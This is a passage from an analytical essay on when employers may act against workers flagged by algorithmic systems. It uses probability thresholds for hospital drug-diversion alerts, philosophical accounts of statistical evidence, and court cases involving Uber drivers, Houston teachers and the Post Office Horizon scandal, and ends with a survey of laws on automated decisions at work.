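Let p be the probability that the worker is guilty, h the harm of acting against an innocent person and m the harm of leaving a guilty one alone. The expected harm of acting is (1 − p) × h, and that of not acting is p × m. Acting is therefore better when

p > h ÷ (h + m).

The same reasoning gave the 0.9 threshold for criminal convictions, but h and m differ from one action to the next.

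A drug thief who goes undetected in a hospital can do great harm. *10 Ways to Halt Drug Diversion by Healthcare Workers* (Clark, 2014) describes a Mayo nurse who injected herself with patients' fentanyl and refilled the syringes with saline, leaving the patients without sedation during their procedures. A Mayo technician who stole drugs infected five patients with hepatitis C, and one of them died. A discreet check of the records does an honest nurse very little harm. If h is one thirtieth of m, the threshold is 1 ÷ 31, or about 3%.

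Dismissal for theft can end an honest nurse's career. If h is nine times m, the threshold is 90%. It can be this high, despite what happened to those patients, because the hospital can take away a nurse's access to the drug cabinet while it investigates. The m for dismissal is then only the extra harm of not dismissing her at once.

Suppose a flagged nurse has a 4% chance of being a thief, the lowest positive predictive value calculated earlier. That is enough to justify the check but far from enough to justify dismissal. If a check does one unit of harm to an honest nurse and a missed thief does 30, checking 100 such nurses, 4 of them thieves, does 96 units of harm and prevents 120. If dismissing an honest nurse does nine units of harm and failing to dismiss a thief does one, dismissing all 100 does 864 units of harm and prevents four.

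However, the calculation assumes that a check always exposes a thief. If checks expose only half of thieves, they prevent half as much harm, the threshold rises to about 6%, and a 4% flag no longer justifies the check.

### When the number is high enough

The rule depends on how probable guilt is but not on what makes it probable. If 95% of agency nurses on Joan's shift stole drugs, and the hospital had no way to learn more, the rule would let it dismiss her for belonging to that group. A defender of the rule could count this unfairness as part of h, along with the damage to honest nurses' incentives. But as long as h is finite, some probability below 100% will still be enough to justify dismissal.

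Adams (2023), in *Bare Statistical Evidence and the Right to Security*, gives a reason to think that no probability, however high, is enough by itself. A tenant whose landlord neglects the smoke detectors is insecure even if there is never a fire. Similarly, a fair-weather friend may never let you down, but doesn't give you the security a real friend would. Adams argues that people on trial have a right to this kind of security. The court must have rules and procedures that guard against wrongfully harming them, and that would still do so if circumstances were different. A court that relies on bare statistics does nothing about the possibility of innocence that the statistics leave open.

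This protection can't be reduced to a probability. In Adams's view, a small risk of officials faking evidence can make us insecure even if a larger risk of an unlucky coincidence does not. The discovery that a Massachusetts laboratory technician had worked under the influence of illegal drugs led to the dismissal of more than 24,000 cases. The dismissals were not based on any measurement of how inaccurate the tests had been.

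Adams writes about courts, but employers also have power over people's basic interests. If a hospital dismisses everyone in a group once the group's theft rate passes 90%, an honest nurse's job depends on how her colleagues behave. Recounting the vials would protect her from being dismissed for their thefts.

The right has limits. Adams accepts statistics that corroborate other evidence, and suggests that convictions on DNA alone may be acceptable because people now see that risk as normal. The public and a hospital's patients also have a right to security, and Adams concedes that the theory alone doesn't settle which right should prevail. The theory faces a more serious difficulty in the workplace, because Adams holds that a community decides together which risks are acceptable. For decades, courts have publicly refused to rely on statistics alone, but an employer can buy software without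 consulting anyone. If enough hospitals dismissed nurses over their scores, that risk might come to seem normal too, and the objection would be much weaker.

### Predictors that people can see and avoid

Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, sets more definite conditions. The law may use a predictor of crime only if people can deliberately control it and can find out that it counts against them. If the law imposes burdens that people can't avoid, those same people must get benefits that outweigh them. Jorgensen's reasoning is that wrongdoing by some members of a group doesn't weaken the other members' claim not to bear extra burdens.

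Control means a realistic chance to avoid the predictor. Joan could in principle refuse night shifts and agency work, but perhaps not if she has rent to pay. She has more control over late disposals, as long as the ward has enough people to witness them. A hospital that keeps its predictors secret fails the second condition, whichever predictors it uses.

Hospitals might reply that thieves would exploit this information. Jorgensen answers that this is a problem only if people can easily change the predictor without changing the conduct it stands for. Students who practise for a law-school entrance test also get better at the reasoning that law school requires. Likewise, if a hospital announces that it flags disposals made after four hours, a thief who complies has less time to swap the drug. Other predictors are easier to game, since a thief who knows that the software flags uncharted doses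 can chart a false one. But Jorgensen asks only that people know which variables count and roughly how, so the hospital could keep its exact thresholds secret.

Jorgensen also holds that the more an action would harm someone, the more resilient our confidence must be, meaning that few new facts could bring it below the threshold. The evidence against Joan is far from resilient, because starting from her ten years' service instead of her agency contract lowered the probability from 11% to about 1%. The missing vial may not be resilient evidence against Ruth either, since a recount might find it. The hospital therefore has a reason to recount before it does anything drastic, even if the probability is already high.

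These conditions apply to criminal law, and Jorgensen allows that secret predictors may be acceptable in many administrative decisions. Prediction may also suit white-collar crime, partly because most suspects are well off and extra scrutiny is little more than a hassle for them, which is true of few agency nurses or parcel packers.

### Evidence that depends on an injustice

Some predictors work only because society has treated people unfairly. In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) compare two programs that tell police where to go. One predicts crime from past records, and the other detects crimes as they happen, using cameras spread evenly across the city. Both send more officers to the same minority neighbourhoods, but the first seems less fair because past records predict crime there partly as a result of segregation and underinvestment, which concentrated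 crime in those areas, whereas a camera would record an assault equally well in a just society.

The first step in their test is to identify what makes the evidence informative. If that mechanism is part of a structural injustice, we imagine a similar world without the injustice and ask whether the evidence would still be informative. If it would not, punitive uses of the evidence require more caution, and there is an additional reason to go ahead with supportive ones.

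Suppose a depot's model predicts lateness from packers' home addresses, because the city has long neglected bus services in its poorer, segregated districts. The address fails the test, so the depot should be wary of disciplining anyone because of it, but it has a good reason to run a shuttle bus. A time clock that records a packer arriving at 8.20 passes, even if the same bus service made the packer late. (Whether the packer is to blame is a separate matter.)

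One objection is that nobody knows what a just world would be like. Loi and colleagues reply that reasonable confidence is enough. In a just world, witnesses would still see suspects running away, but postcodes probably wouldn't predict who repays a loan. Workplace cases are harder when people disagree about what is unjust. If agency nurses steal more because of low pay, the result depends on whether the pay is unjust or merely a bad deal.

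Evidence can also pass Loi and colleagues' principle, which they describe as a filter, and still be a poor basis for dismissal. If thefts are more common at night because there are fewer witnesses, the correlation may not involve any injustice, so Joan's night shift passes. But nobody can tell from her shift what she did. A hospital that used only this principle would let through much of the evidence that Adams and Jorgensen reject.

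### When a flag only starts an inquiry

Defenders of these systems often say that a flag is only a reason to look further. Kenneth Mishark, who helps lead diversion prevention at the Mayo Clinic in Arizona, says in Wolters Kluwer's *Better awareness and data-driven tools are first steps in combating drug diversion* (2023) that the software lets a hospital say, "We have a clue. Let's track it." This is a good defense of a discreet check, which takes little evidence to justify, and most of the objections above are much weaker if nothing worse follows. But inquiries can also harm innocent people, and they don't always correct the flag's mistakes.

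One problem with acting on flags is how many innocent people they affect. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) explains that as security systems monitor more attributes, more innocent people match a suspicious pattern by chance. According to *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025), the European Union's screening of air passengers would be expected to wrongly flag 500,000 people a year even if it were 99.9% accurate.

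The same innocent workers may come under suspicion repeatedly. A nurse who looks after the sickest patients will dispose of drugs late every month. Suppose a record check exposes 80% of thieves and clears every honest nurse. Once it has cleared her, the probability that she is a thief falls from 4% to 0.8%, well below the threshold for another check. If the software flags her next month for the same reason, the flag adds almost no new evidence, so the hospital should not start again from 4%. It may be tempted to because checks are now so quick. Users of the software told Knight and colleagues that a record audit took 10 to 30 minutes, down from hours.

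Investigators may also anchor on the flag, starting from the assumption that it is right and adjusting too little. Dillon advises hospitals that if they don't find theft, "you're probably not looking hard enough". This is sensible advice for a whole hospital, where somebody probably is stealing, but an investigator who applied it to one nurse could never clear her. Mayo's experts also warn that thieves are often the best workers, who come in early, stay late and offer to help. If an investigator counts both diligence and sloppy records against a nurse, little she does can count in her favour. Diligence is evidence of theft only if it is more common among thieves than among honest staff, and a few memorable cases can't establish that.

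Jorgensen describes a related danger in court. If a high score is enough for an adverse judgment but not necessary for one, it doesn't restrain judges who are already biased. It adds its own errors to theirs and gives the process a "veneer" of objectivity. A hospital could reduce anchoring by mixing the flagged nurse's records with those of several colleagues and not telling the auditor which nurse was flagged.

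### What a confession is worth

The Mayo Clinic estimates that about 75% of investigations into suspected diversion end in a confession. Mishark says that in most suspected cases, camera footage exonerates the person, for instance by showing an innocent miscount. Both claims come from Mayo, but they can't describe the same set of cases. Presumably the confessions come mainly from people who were still under suspicion after earlier checks had cleared others, so the 75% estimate may not mean that investigators usually suspect the right person at first.

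A confession is less reliable if the hospital interviews people before doing the checks. Suppose that 90% of thieves confess when interviewed, and so do 2% of honest staff. If 80 of 100 people interviewed after the checks are thieves, the hospital can expect 72 true confessions and fewer than one false one. If it skips the checks and interviews 100 people straight after a flag that is right 4% of the time, it can expect 3.6 true confessions and 1.9 false ones, so about a third will be false even though the interviews are the same. The 2% is invented, and Mayo's estimate can't be used to find the real figure because it doesn't separate true confessions from false ones.

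Innocent people can have reasons to confess. A nurse may fear for her licence, or hope that admitting to a problem will get her treatment instead of police involvement. The interview itself can add to the pressure. A checklist from Wolters Kluwer (2025) advises giving the suspect minimal time to prepare and watching for behavioural cues. Surprise makes it harder for a thief to invent a story, but it also prevents an innocent nurse from looking up which patient she was with. Wolters Kluwer's *Key stages of drug diversion investigations* (2026) recommends compassionate interviewing, which is better, although kindness can also persuade people to make false admissions. Investigators can test a confession by checking whether it contains details that they didn't supply and can verify, such as where the empty vials are.

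### What an inquiry must add

A 4% probability is odds of 1 to 24, and a 90% threshold for dismissal is odds of 9 to 1. Before a hospital can dismiss a flagged nurse under the rule, its inquiry has to find evidence that multiplies the odds by about 200. Rereading the records behind the flag can't do that, because the 4% is already based on them.

The inquiry should begin by recounting the stock and finding out who else could have taken Ruth's missing vial. When Mayo reviewed its own procedures, it listed staff sharing cabinet passwords, drugs left unattended and witnesses signing for disposals they hadn't watched. Any of these could make an honest nurse appear responsible for a colleague's theft. Suppose the checks rule out most innocent explanations and multiply the odds that Ruth stole the vial by five. The probability that she did is then about 17%, which may justify suspending her access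 to the cabinet but not dismissing her.

The inquiry then needs evidence that a guilty act would leave and an innocent one would not. Clark describes a Mayo nurse who gave a colleague a vial of fentanyl and a syringe, then noticed the colleague using a different syringe on the patient. The laboratory found no fentanyl in that second syringe. Ruth might be 100 times as likely to return a syringe of saline labelled as leftover fentanyl if she were a thief as if she were innocent. Finding such a syringe would raise the probability that she is a thief to about 95%, provided that nobody else had handled it.

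Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2024), in *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness*, call such evidence diagnostic because the facts of the crime cause it, and contrast it with traits that merely predict crime. They think allowing only diagnostic evidence would be too strict, since predictive evidence can help explain what happened. It can also show where to look. *Drug diverters may show no signs of addiction* describes a newly qualified nurse in Tennessee who became an extreme statistical outlier within three days of first working alone. She had been taking out duplicate doses, giving one to the patient and keeping the other. Patients in severe pain might explain a high total, but not two withdrawals for a single dose.

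Finally, the inquiry needs the worker's own account. Dana knows about the tape gun and Ruth may know that her patient moved to another ward, but either fact may be missing from the records. For Ruth's account to be useful, the hospital has to tell her which vial it is asking about, show her the records and give her time to check them. Her account also matters in judging fault, which physical evidence may not settle. A camera might show a nurse leaving with a vial in her pocket. If she says she forgot it was there, the investigator can find out whether she rang the pharmacy that night.

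## Workers dismissed or prosecuted on a system's output

Courts and inquiries have examined three cases in which organisations acted on a system's output while the accused workers had little access to the data they needed to defend themselves.

### Uber and Ola drivers

Ride-hailing companies log the route, timing and price of each trip, and their software searches the logs for signs of fraud. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases that drivers had brought against Uber and Ola under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of one of the rulings, says that Uber had accused six drivers of fraud or other harmful activities and deactivated their accounts. Ola gave its drivers a "fraud probability score".

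Sterling's Reuters report on a later case, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, gives two examples of what Uber's systems treated as suspected fraud: taking unnecessary detours to inflate the fare, and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Trip data can show a long route or an abandoned trip, but the driver's intent to cheat has to be inferred. A closed road, a passenger who asked to stop at a cash machine or a poor satellite signal could produce the same long route. A driver can't offer such an explanation without knowing which trip looked suspicious.

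Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the deactivations. The lower court accepted this, but the Court of Appeal found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers. WageIndicator reports that the court had no example of Uber's risk team contacting a blocked driver and using the conversation to reach its final decision. The finding mattered legally because Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. It also affects the quality of the evidence, because a reviewer who rereads the trip data without speaking to anyone is unlikely to learn that a passenger asked for a detour.

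The court did not decide whether the drivers had cheated. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that it granted most of their requests for information. Uber had to give drivers the personal data behind the deactivations to check. According to the drivers' union, ADCU, in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, Uber also had to disclose the factors in its decisions and their weights at an aggregate level. The personal data are probably more useful to an innocent driver, because knowing that detours count heavily doesn't help anyone explain a particular detour. The court also rejected trade secrets as a reason for withholding relevant information, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. Six months later, a lower court found that Uber had still not complied for two drivers.

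In a separate 2021 case, the district court had ordered Uber to restore drivers' accounts within a week (UK Human Rights Blog, *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm*, 2021). That was a default judgment, so the court never tested the evidence of fraud either.

The Dutch data protection regulator returned to the issue in August 2026, when it fined Uber €824,990,000 over deactivations between 2018 and 2022. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator CNIL, reports that the Dutch regulator found no human involvement in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, or in temporary or permanent deactivations for low ratings. Uber plans to appeal. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that in 2021 it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over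 low ratings. A blocked driver earns nothing even during a brief suspension, unlike a nurse whom the hospital suspends on full pay.

There are few figures on how often such suspensions are wrong. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a survey of platform workers in Texas by the campaign group Human Rights Watch. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. The survey relied on workers' own accounts, so it gives only a rough idea of the error rate.

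### Houston's teachers

From 2011 to 2015, the Houston school district rated its teachers with EVAAS, a value-added model that the software company SAS ran on pupils' test scores. The district divided each teacher's score by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, and gave the lowest of five ratings to anyone below −2, inferring that these teachers were ineffective. In 2012 it made low value-added scores a reason for not renewing a contract. It also set a goal of having at least 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective leave, but only between a fifth and a quarter of them left in each school year from 2011–12 to 2013–14.

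The teachers' union sued, and the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas refused to throw out the claim that the system denied teachers due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure (*Amended Summary Judgment Opinion*, 2017). SAS kept its code secret from both the teachers and the district, and the district neither checked the scores nor paid anyone else to do so. Rothstein, the economist who had tested value-added models in North Carolina, was an expert for the teachers and could not reproduce the scores, even with much more access to the code than a teacher would get.

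A teacher's own data would not have been enough, because the model compared her pupils with everyone else's, so an error in one teacher's data could change another's score. The district also would not promptly correct mistakes. It told teachers that changing one person's information would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might alter all the other scores, a problem the judge called "house-of-cards fragility".

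The closest precedent concerned two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after a laboratory reported traces of cocaine in their urine. The samples had since been destroyed, so the controllers could not have them retested, and an appeal court overturned the dismissals. The Houston judge thought the teachers' argument was in one respect stronger, because laboratories have an accepted way to detect cocaine but experts still dispute how to measure good teaching.

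But the judge counted a score as accurate if SAS had calculated it correctly from the right data by its own method. Whether such a score measured the teacher's effect on pupils was a separate question, and the teachers lost on it. They argued that the scores were biased by the type and size of class and varied with the choice of model or test. The judge held that, even if they were right, the constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools" that have some rational connection to their goal. Rothstein himself had agreed that there was pretty good evidence of a correlation between the scores and teachers' causal effects on test results. The district therefore did not have to rule out other causes of a low score, though it might have to let teachers check the calculations.

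In a Tennessee case about teachers' bonuses, one of the precedents the judge discussed, the court wrongly reasoned that a 68% confidence level was enough because a civil claim needs a probability of only 51%. The two figures measure different things. Suppose a district has 1,000 teachers, of whom 50 are truly poor and the rest exactly average, and it acts against everyone who scores more than one standard error below average. Luck alone will put about 150 of the 950 average teachers (16%) in that group. Even if the group also includes all 50 poor teachers, they will make up only about a quarter of it.

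The Houston case never went to trial. According to the union's AFT press release, the district agreed in a settlement to restrict its use of value-added scores and to pay $237,000 towards the union's legal costs.

### The Post Office and Horizon

Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu, recorded sales, cash and stock at British post office branches from 1999 onwards. Self-employed subpostmasters ran many of these branches. The software calculated how much money a branch should hold, and any gap between that figure and the operator's count was a shortfall. Horizon was not a predictive model and gave nobody a risk score, but the Post Office used its output to accuse people, often without other evidence that money was missing.

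To treat the shortfall as theft, the Post Office had to assume that the operator had taken the money, which ignored miscounts and thefts by other staff. It also had to assume that the branch had really lost the money, which ignored faults in the software. At Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015, the screen froze when an operator tried to record a transfer of £8,000 in cash, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. In 2019, Mr Justice Fraser gave a judgment in a civil case that 555 claimants had brought against the Post Office. He found that bugs had repeatedly caused false discrepancies and that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts remotely.

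The Post Office brought its own prosecutions, more than 700 by 2015. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal in London quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it. In those 39 cases, the prosecution had depended on Horizon's data and had no independent evidence of a loss. The other three appeals failed because the court decided that Horizon's reliability had not been essential to the case. The judges found that the Post Office had failed to investigate properly or disclose what it knew about the system's faults. It had treated an unexplained shortfall as a proven loss, which in effect required defendants to prove their innocence.

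Jo Hamilton, after whom the case is named, pleaded guilty to false accounting after signing off figures she could not make balance. The Post Office had also charged her with theft, although its own investigator had found no evidence that she stole anything, and it dropped that charge. By pleading guilty she admitted, correctly, that the accounts were false, but she had no way of knowing why.

Such cases were harder to defend because English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. The presumption grew out of cases about mechanical devices such as speedometers and traffic lights. A 1984 law had required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer was working properly, but Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999 because it was burdensome and seemed to serve little purpose. In theory, a defendant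 only has to produce some evidence of a fault, and the prosecution must then prove that the system was reliable. But the best evidence is usually in error logs and reports from other branches, which a subpostmaster doesn't have.

The presumption is sensible for traffic lights, because people tend to notice a broken one. Software can work perfectly for years at one branch and fail at another after an unusual sequence of keystrokes. Even a very low error rate may not justify blaming the operator. Suppose 14,000 branches balance their accounts once a month, and one balance in 10,000 contains a large false shortfall. That makes about 17 false shortfalls a year. If 30 operators a year steal enough to cause equally large real ones, more than a third of the large shortfalls are false, even though Horizon gets 99.99% of balances right.

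In 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing most of the remaining convictions. Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, concluded in the first volume of its report in July 2025 that senior people at the Post Office knew, or should have known, that the early version of Horizon could make errors. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice had opened a call for evidence on reforming the presumption. It asked whether stricter rules should apply to software-generated evidence, leaving out simpler material such as text messages and breathalyser readings.

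### Data about other people

In each case, the workers had to account for a pattern, but a company held the information needed to explain it. Uber had the trip logs, SAS had the code and all the pupils' scores, and Fujitsu had the error reports.

Two of the cases also show the limits of a right to one's own data. The Houston teachers needed other teachers' results to check their scores. A subpostmaster could have gone through every transaction at the branch without learning that other branches had the same fault. A list of those branches was often the most useful evidence for the defence, because it pointed to a common cause other than dishonest operators.

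### What the law requires now

Several laws now deal with automated decisions at work:

| Law | What it offers workers | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A general ban on solely automated decisions with serious effects. Where an exception applies, a worker can usually ask for human intervention and contest the decision | Applies since 2018 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Information about automated systems, a human decision on any suspension or dismissal, reasons in writing and a review | Due in national law by 2 December 2026 |
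| EU AI Act, employment rules | Notice, human oversight and an explanation of the system's role in a decision | Originally due in August 2026. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay them to December 2027 at the latest |
| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended | Notice when an employer uses AI in decisions such as discipline or discharge, and a ban on discriminatory effects | Applies since January 2026 |
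| California privacy regulations | Notice, access to information about the decision, and usually an opt-out or a human appeal, when technology replaces or largely replaces human judgment | Employers must comply from January 2027 |

All but four EU countries missed the deadline for the Platform Work Directive, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026). *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia have introduced parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli, writing the day before the deadline, counted three, leaving out Lithuania. They found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

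These laws generally don't require an employer to show that the worker caused the pattern, let alone a particular loss. Suppose Dana's depot wants to dismiss her because her overall damage rate is twice her colleagues'. A manager with full authority could study the figures, make the decision personally, explain it truthfully and consider her objection. That could satisfy the duties of human review and explanation even if nobody compared her with colleagues who pack as much glass. The right to contest the decision would help her only if she knew to ask for that comparison.

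The GDPR's requirements for explanations have become stricter. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an intelligible account of how a system actually used their data, and suggested that a company might explain how different data would have changed the result. Such an explanation covers the system's result but not the event behind it. For example, telling a driver that a shorter route would have prevented the flag doesn't establish why the route was long.

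Ordinary dismissal law can come closer to requiring causal evidence. In Britain, an employer that dismisses an employee for misconduct must genuinely believe the person is guilty and have reasonable grounds for that belief after a reasonable investigation. A tribunal could well find an investigation unreasonable if it ignored an obvious innocent explanation. But this protection covers only employees, and many drivers and most subpostmasters have worked as self-employed contractors. The directive's other main reform may therefore matter as much as its rules on algorithms. As Simet and Bacciarelli explain, anyone whose work a platform controls will count as its employee by default, unless the company proves otherwise.

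### A right to test the system

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, argues that workers and other affected people need evidence as well as explanations. Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. In the cases that had ended, people with at least partial access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, while people with no access succeeded in one of 11. Among people with access, the quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference. About 94% succeeded whether they received a detailed explanation or none.

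Stewart acknowledges that these figures cannot show that access wins cases. Lawyers may turn down clients who have no evidence, and claimants with strong cases may be more likely to obtain it. Stewart also coded borderline cases as partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable claims about the system, and as no access if their claims remained general. Claimants with specific claims would probably do better anyway, so the measure of access partly measures the strength of the case. One researcher did all the coding, and only 11 cases without access had ended.

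The proposal rests mainly on fairness and doesn't need the statistics to be causal. After an adverse decision, a person would have 30 days to request access to a test version of the same model. They could change the inputs up to 50 times and see whether the result changed. The organisation would not have to reveal its code. If a change that shouldn't matter turned a rejection into an acceptance, the person would have grounds for appeal, and the organisation would have to justify the difference.

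Such a right could help Joan, the agency nurse on nights. If she changed "agency" to "permanent" and nothing else, her score would fall from 70 to 45, below the threshold of 60, and the flag would disappear. This would prove that the flag depended on her contract, which no general description of the model could do. However, for systems that detect fraud, Stewart would allow access only through licensed representatives or regulators, in case people use the tests to evade detection. That exception might well cover both the hospital's software and Uber's.

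Changing the inputs is a causal experiment, but it tests only what produces the score. If Ruth removed the missing vial from her record, her score would fall from 70 to 25. That would confirm why the software flagged her, but not what happened to the vial. The experiment would not have helped a subpostmaster much either, because Horizon's figures were wrong before anyone drew a conclusion from them. Stewart also calls for ways to verify the inputs and compare similar cases, which would have been more useful to someone who needed Fujitsu's error reports.
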